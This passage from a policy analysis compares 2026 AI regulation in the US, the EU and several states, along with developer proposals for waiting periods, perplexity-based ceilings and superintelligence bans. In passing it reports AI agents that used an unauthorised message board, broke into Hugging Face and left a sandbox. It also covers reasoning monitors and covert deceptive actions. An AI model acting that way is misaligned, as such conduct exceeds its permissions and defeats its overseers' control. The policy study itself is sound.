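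The diagnosis fits Anthropic's case exactly, since Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence. It fits OpenAI's less well, because the company received a request and calls its cooperation voluntary. The argument that OpenAI had no real choice is based on timing, since the request came less than two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. This is plausible, though only OpenAI's managers know how much that influenced them.

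### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies reviewed a draft in Washington the next day, and Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials had no plans to publish the framework.

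The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The models it covers, its thresholds and its list of trusted partners remained unknown to everyone else, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the deadlines, the grounds for requesting a delay or the way to contest a decision. Larger companies have read the draft, so they can prepare for the process in a way that small developers cannot.

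On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor with full access could find a badly sealed sandbox long before a model's release. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore the auditor's findings without penalty.

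### The European Union's rules

A developer can tell from the EU's published rules whether they apply to its model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron, the imaginary model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be at 20 times the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model would cross it. The developer could argue that Heron was an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

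Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

The developer needs no approval before launch, but the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

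If Heron's developer earned only its $2 billion a year from AI products, the maximum fine would be $60 million, about 11 days' revenue. The developer might rather pay that than withdraw Heron, unless continued refusal brought further fines. For a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe, damage to its relations with the regulator may matter more than the money.

A developer has far better protection under EU rules than Anthropic had in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Going to court does not normally suspend a Commission decision, so the company may have to comply before the court rules. In the Fable 5 dispute, these steps would have given Anthropic a formal opportunity to show that other models could do the same things. They would also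 have taken longer, and the model would have stayed on sale in the meantime, even if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared.

The EU's rules only partly cover AI models before their release. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and it must assess risks that arise from development. But Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97 also excludes a model that a company uses purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The rules would probably not cover the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release.

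LawAI's doubt about which incidents developers must report is understandable given how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that steals passwords from a software company does not clearly cause any of these.

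The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model after they become aware of it. Signing the code is voluntary, so the clearest rule on such breaches, the most common type of incident in 2026, binds only the companies that sign. The Commission could narrow the gap with guidance on what counts as serious harm to property, such as whether stolen data qualify.

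By the start of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. It must investigate and hear the developer before it can impose a fine, so it was too early to judge the system by its penalties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, a subject few other laws mention.

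A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As in Anthropic's framework, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also chosen transparency. These laws can expose a developer that breaks its own promises, but they don't give any official the job of deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

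### Who can refuse, and who can appeal

The regimes differ most in how much they regulate work inside the laboratory and in what a developer can do about a refusal. Developers have the least protection under the Commerce Department's letter. Its likely legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution.

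| Regime | Training and internal use | Who can say no | Appeal against a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Developers may submit unfinished models; no control over training runs or internal use | Nobody, under the order's text | None in the order; the framework is secret |
| Export-control letter | Foreign staff lose access; training can continue | The Commerce Department | Very limited review in court |
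| White House accord | Depends on each company's internal controls | Only the company | No official refusal to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Some duties begin during training; most purely internal use is exempt | The Commission, after release | EU courts |
| State transparency laws | California requires reports on risks from internal use; no approval of training | Nobody | No refusal to appeal; developers can contest penalties in court |

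The June letter applied to Anthropic's own employees, but it restricted them by nationality rather than by what they were doing. An American employee could still have used Mythos 5 to build its successor, while a foreign colleague could not have used it to fix a security flaw.

Reviews of releases also missed activity elsewhere in the same companies. OpenAI's agents were using their unauthorised message board when the administration cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face within days. Officials had spent two weeks considering who could buy a finished product. The executive order would not have led them to the research model, because it ties the government's period of access to a planned release.

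### From a quick withdrawal to a workable standard

The Fable 5 episode showed that a government can get a frontier model off the market within hours if the developer is in its territory, controls the computers the model runs on, and obeys. This does not apply to open-weight models.

Deciding when to use the power is harder. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal would score each technique on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little skill it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. A technique that let any beginner attack power grids with one prompt would score high on most of the four points.

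With such a scale, both sides could have known in advance what would justify a recall. Its weakness is that the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to assess. A regulator could adopt the four criteria but set its own thresholds for action and have its own testers do the scoring. The scale would still cover only misuse by customers, so an agent that leaves its sandbox unprompted would need a separate standard.

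Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the restrictions of June and July prevented any attacks. Companies used the delay to strengthen safeguards, but defenders lost access to tools for finding flaws in their own systems. Both disputes ended within three weeks because the developers cooperated. If a developer believed its model was safe and refused to withdraw it, a court would have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

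## Waiting periods and capability ceilings proposed by developers

A licence determines whether one model may go ahead. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed rules on how soon the next model may follow and how capable it may be. Developers could continue their work but would have to wait a fixed time, or meet a safety condition, before each new step. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this "pacing the frontier" and defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

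Amodei had used the phrase in September as the title of an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports his worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That was a personal forecast, and the period had not ended by December. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

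The September essay asked companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and a pace, and governments to seek an agreement that included China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Amodei's five principles

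On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turns the idea into an outline for legislation. It would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

- Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model, start to use it internally or release it, and they make serious incidents public.
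- A government agency, or a third party it has approved, tests models and audits companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- A model that is much more capable than its predecessors may not help to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
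- Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can block their training or deployment.

In June, Amodei would still have let developers train models without interference. The power to block training and internal use covers unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This power is still weaker than a training licence because developers can begin a training run unless officials intervene.

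The standards linked to capability also shift some of the burden of proof. Officials need evidence that a model is dangerous to block it for posing an unacceptable risk, but they only need to show that a safeguard is absent to block it for missing a standard. For example, a developer might have to protect its weights against foreign intelligence services before training a model above a certain capability level, whether or not anyone had tried to steal them.

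Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts that risk reports and audits would change much, because a reluctant company could follow the wording of the requirements and ignore their purpose. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one as its real policy.

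### How a wait slows self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei writes that current AI cannot yet do this alone but may be able to soon. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each model shortens the time needed to build the next, people have less time to study each new one.

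A simplified example shows the effect of a waiting period. Suppose a developer needs 120 days of research to build its next model, and help from each new model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, researchers continue working with the newest model the rule allows. The table gives the day each successor would be ready, ignoring training time.

| Waiting period | First successor | Second | Third | Fourth |
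|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 225 |
| 14 days | Day 120 | Day 187 | Day 224 | Day 246 |
| 80 days | Day 120 | Day 220 | Day 280 | Day 320 |

An 80-day wait, which falls within Amodei's range, would delay the fourth successor by 95 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by three weeks. Neither would stop the acceleration. Even with the longer wait, the gap between models would shrink from 120 days to 40. The third successor would be ready 20 days before the second was allowed to help with research, so staff would have to study two unfamiliar models at once. A fixed period therefore becomes less adequate as progress speeds up, which is a good reason to let an agency extend it.

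Anthropic is trying out the 14-day version. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the model may not work on research meant to make later models more capable. The model may work on safety and security during the wait once the company has judged it safe for internal use. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which category research belongs to. The distinction can be hard to draw even in good faith, since a single fix to the training software may both close a security hole and make the next run faster.

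A statute could avoid some of these arguments by denying the new model access to the code and computers used to build its successor. Inspectors could then check access records instead of judging the purpose of each task. Lawmakers would also have to stop developers from splitting one large improvement into several small ones, perhaps by comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

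### Why Amodei opposes a stop

Amodei calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is a reason to oppose an American pause that China does not join, but not one that binds both countries. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it were not.

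The case for slowing down depends heavily on that missing explanation. Another year could be enough to solve a hard engineering problem, but if the lack of control is a fundamental limit, a waiting period would only postpone the danger.

Competition also limits how long a country could wait by itself. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, the 80-day wait had caused a 95-day delay by the fourth model, about half of a six-month lead. He therefore combines the waiting period with export controls meant to slow China down.

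### OpenAI's rising ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They fear that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

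The first condition would be monitorability, the ability to tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now monitor models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested on 22 November that developers should not cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027 and doubts that progress in monitoring would keep up.

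Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They rely on standards shared between companies, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. Companies may not be free to agree on such standards. Amodei has warned that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

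A legislature could adopt the ceiling, but it would have to turn "monitorable" into a test. An agency might secretly train 100 forbidden behaviours into copies of a model and require the developer's monitors to find at least 95. Passing would be useful evidence, although planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. If no monitoring method ever passed, a ceiling adopted as temporary would become a permanent ban on anything above it. Lawmakers should specify in the statute whether they intend that result or must vote again after a set number of years.

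### Perplexity as a legal measure

OpenAI wants to express the thresholds partly in perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage it has not seen before, stopping before each word, and records the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. (Models really predict tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.)

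Suppose that a passage has three words, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The same result would come from giving each word a probability of 1/4, since 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 is also 1/64. Perplexity is the inverse of that typical probability, so here it is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. In general, for n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

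perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a ceiling on capability would take the form of a minimum perplexity.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test set. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI says its models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once their scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know which. A legal limit at 0.7 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and officials could not point to a particular danger.

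Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it reflects the gains developers keep making in how much they get from the same amount of computation. A FLOP count misses these gains. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Laboratories measure perplexity on different test data, so their scores are not comparable. A model scores better on repetitive computer code than on poetry because the next word is easier to guess. OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)). Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models both give the word "football" a probability of 1/16, the one that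 treats it as a single token has a perplexity of 16 on that word, while the one that reads "foot" and "ball" separately, with a probability of 1/4 for each, has a perplexity of 4.

A regulator could largely solve this problem by writing a new test passage, keeping it secret and calculating the score per character instead of per token. It would still have to choose the kind of text, because a test in English prose might miss a model that had become exceptionally good at code.

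Longer reasoning creates a more serious gap, because it improves a model's answers without changing its perplexity. A student given an hour for an exam question will usually do better than one given a minute, although both know the same amount. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model was far more capable. OpenAI made most of those gains after pre-training. A minimum perplexity set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

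Pachocki lists both weaknesses and adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach (Mint's *Explained*). As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so a limit that seemed only slightly too loose could allow much more intelligent models. Google DeepMind researchers also point out that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity could reasonably trigger an inspection, but a law that used it as the only ceiling would leave developers free to add capability in other ways. OpenAI proposes combining it with other evaluations, which would bring back the problems of testing for specific abilities.

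### Whether developers keep their own limits

Until a legislature acts, any waiting period or ceiling depends on the company that announced it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for handling the risks of new models, Anthropic once promised unconditionally to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

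This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary limits, because such promises have to withstand competition. Anthropic has still shown some restraint by moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the work is not good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems.

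Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The net delay is somewhat shorter, since he says in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time (Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*).

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month on 26 October, before it listed its shares. Tech Trenches accepts that there was a real delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But Mowshowitz says developers have not given evaluators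 the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

OpenAI's record differs because both of its 2026 pauses followed failures. The August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The agent contacted a public chatbot 23 days later, which led to the second pause. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as a decision OpenAI made at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards.

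The two pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work after something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that it would stop at a threshold agreed in advance if nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was about to overtake it.

### Too weak or too convenient

Slowing development would not satisfy Representative Casar's call for a ban, because a capability ceiling that rises over time would let developers approach uncontrollable systems in stages. Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's measures but considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate. He thinks companies competing to match that practice would still be racing towards superintelligence.

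Other critics think the proposals serve the companies that made them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that only large developers can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep others out. He also says that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the power to stop AI (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Alberto reports that China's Global Times called the September plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

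The timing has encouraged suspicion. Amodei's November essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw an earlier call for a pause as business strategy because it came days after the company had confidentially filed for the listing. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the self-interest is a reason to have someone else draft the details.

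The complaint that these measures protect large companies applies to some more than others. Audits, evaluators and licence applications burden small developers most. A waiting period only for models that advanced the frontier would mainly delay the leaders, and a rival could use the time to catch up. A perplexity limit would favour OpenAI if it were measured on OpenAI's own test data.

Voluntary restraint puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run. A law that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage, but Anthropic could still fall behind competitors outside the law's reach.

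## Writing a ban on superintelligence or on large training runs

A ban that applied to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of restraint, but drafters have to define what it forbids. Developers could go to prison for breaking it, so they need to know in advance what is illegal. Drafters can define the forbidden system by its outcome (AI that surpasses people), by a dangerous ability (such as designing a biological weapon) or by the computation used to train it. The outcome definition is closest to the danger, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether a system will meet it. Developers can easily calculate the training computation, measured in FLOP, before they start, though it is only loosely related to the danger. Most drafts therefore combine these methods.

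### Surpassing whom, and at what?

The best-known definition by outcome comes from a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its introduction described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A criminal statute has to be more precise than a public appeal about which humans and which tasks it means.

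Suppose inspectors give 100 mental tasks to Heron, the imaginary model used earlier to compare licences. It beats the typical adult at 85 of them, the typical professional at 55 and the best living specialist at 15. Heron falls well short of the statement's definition. But a law against AI that exceeds human performance at most tasks would cover Heron if "human" meant a typical professional, but not if it meant the best specialist. The choice of tasks matters as much. If the inspectors added 50 tasks that Heron fails, such as running an office for a year, the same model's score against professionals would drop from 55% to 37%.

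### Would the Sanders–Casar bill catch models already on sale?

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Landes gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Both bills were still in committee after the November elections, and they will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them.

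The definition changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed on 3 September, would ban any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

That wording would very probably have covered models already on sale. Leading models pass medical examinations and write most of the code at major AI companies, and the summary did not require them to be better than people. "A broad range" of tasks does not have to mean most tasks. The words about easy modification would have widened the ban further, because a different harness can sharply raise a model's performance without retraining, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

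The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar. The AI must now exceed human performance "across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the test in the bill itself as most domains "or tasks". The extra words could matter in court, because a model might beat doctors at 60 of 100 medical tasks and still be a worse doctor if the other 40 include deciding which patient needs help first.

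Models now on sale probably fall outside the new definition if courts compare them with competent professionals across most kinds of mental work, but they come much closer to meeting it if the comparison is with the average adult, task by task. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves open whether it would prohibit some.

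Other parts of the bill are more likely to affect current products. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Any chatbot that can write a plausible lie on request has the capacity to deceive. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, and a rule requiring such monitoring would be far milder than a ban.

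The bill's temporary pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. By late 2025, the largest training runs had probably used ten times that many. Because the pause is on development, a company might still be allowed to sell an existing model but not to improve it. The law would need to specify whether fixing a security flaw counts as development.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Because of this usage, a law that banned superintelligence without defining it could seem to cover ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

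### An offence that nobody can see coming

Lawyers can object to any definition based on outcomes because a court can apply it only after the forbidden system exists. Testers need at least a partly trained model to find out whether it surpasses people. If it does, the developer has already broken the law, and the public already faces the danger the law was supposed to prevent.

The bill's second test makes this worse because it covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and nobody could safely run an experiment to settle whether a system can do that. Landes warns that the definition must survive constitutional scrutiny. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid.

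One reply is to punish developers for the risk they take. A driver who takes a blind bend at twice the speed limit is reckless even if the road turns out to be empty. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate it. If a company's own forecast gave its next model a one in ten chance of surpassing people, a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to start training. Developers already make such forecasts, as OpenAI did when it linked future perplexity scores to new abilities. But prosecutions based on forecasts would encourage companies to stop writing them down, so the law would also have to require them.

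A legislature could instead require developers to test a model during training and stop the run while its ability is still some margin below the prohibited level. This works only if ability rises smoothly between tests, which it does not always do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, avoids the problem in its 2025 draft treaty. The treaty defines superintelligence much as the bill's second test does, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It then presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on training computation without permission is trying to build such a system. Inspectors therefore only have to count operations, and they can act before a superintelligence exists. The presumption would also catch a developer training a large but harmless model, so the draft allows exemptions in fields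 such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports acting early, since nuclear law also applies before a bomb explodes, but it doesn't show what to control. Nuclear law can restrict enriched uranium and plutonium, whose role in a bomb physicists understand well. AI has no ingredient as specific as these, since the same chips and training methods also produce harmless models.

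### Naming the dangerous ability

A ban on a specific ability gives testers something narrower to look for. They can establish that a model helps to design weapons without deciding whether it is smarter than people in general. The ban would also apply only to models with the harmful ability, whatever their size.

The sponsors have not treated these abilities consistently. The 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban itself. The summary issued the same day instead had the new agency supervise the removal of that ability and of the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Even an order to remove an ability could force a developer to withdraw its model if the removal had to be complete, because known training methods make unwanted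 behaviour rarer without reliably eliminating it.

A ban on models that can deceive would cover every capable language model, because they can all write fiction, play poker or draft a misleading advertisement. Lawmakers are presumably worried about models that tend to deceive their operators without being asked. Testers can measure how often a model does this, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with the o3 model's covert actions. A statute could set a maximum rate of one covert act in 10,000 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a covert act to support the claim that a model meets this limit, and the result would be weaker evidence if the model recognised the tests.

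A model's help with weapons has to be measured against what people could do without it. Suppose 100 volunteers each try to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Ten succeed with a search engine, 15 with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 18 with Heron. Heron raises the success rate by eight percentage points over the search engine, but by only three over the open-weight model. A ban on "uplift" that does not specify the comparison leaves the agency to choose between these figures.

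The term "self-modification" can also cover too much. In a literal sense, a programming agent modifies its own functions when it edits the instructions file it reads at startup. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is worded more narrowly. According to Congress Docket, its definition of superintelligence combines long periods of autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains and the potential for self-modification *to circumvent human control*. An agent that only tidied its notes would not meet that definition, but one that rewrote the software monitoring it might.

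Casar has said that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, and the press release refers to the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". Drafters would have to decide how much of the work humans must do for a company to comply. A researcher who approves 500 changes a day without reading them is still involved but has little control. A simpler rule would permanently keep a model away from its successor's training code, as a waiting period could do temporarily. That rule would also stop the model from correcting a trivial error in the code, so it would be stricter than it appears.

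In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Targeting this combination leaves many valuable products alone, such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general, and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, which can be superhuman at one job. Developers would still argue about degree, because companies are adding autonomy to general models in small steps and no single step turns a chatbot into an agent.

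### Counting operations

A ban can also use an existing model to set its limit. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a 2023 open letter's request that laboratories pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training computation, so its competitors could not know exactly what the limit was.

A FLOP threshold avoids this because developers can estimate the total before they start. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is:

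training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the Sanders–Casar threshold. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

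| Training computation | Where the figure appears | Most text a 100-billion-parameter model could train on | Heron's planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 1.7 trillion tokens | 200 times the figure |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 17 trillion tokens | 20 times |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | "Advanced" system in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 170 trillion tokens | Twice |
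| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's proposed cap | 1,700 trillion tokens | One-fifth |

The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest, and the proposals also differ widely in purpose. MIRI would forbid training runs smaller than many that developers have already completed, and would require them to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. Aguirre's cap would allow Heron but stop a run five times larger. A lawmaker who thinks today's models are tolerable but much stronger ones are not would find MIRI's limit needlessly low, while one who expects the next improvement in algorithms to make a modest run dangerous would find Aguirre's far too high.

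The formula can give too high a figure for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a common way to save computation. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An official who put the full trillion into the formula would get 9 × 10²⁵, twenty times too many, and would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵. The law should therefore count the operations that the chips perform and treat the formula as an estimate.

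A ban on large training runs should also specify which kinds of operation it counts. FLOP strictly refers to floating-point arithmetic, in which numbers can have decimal places, but chips can do some training calculations with whole numbers. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching to whole numbers.

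### How a fixed threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold improvement each year.

If efficiency improves exactly threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10²³. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10²². A hundred Nvidia H100 chips would need more than three years for the original run, but 43 days for the first of these smaller runs and five and a half days for the second. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but the ratios between these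 times would be similar.

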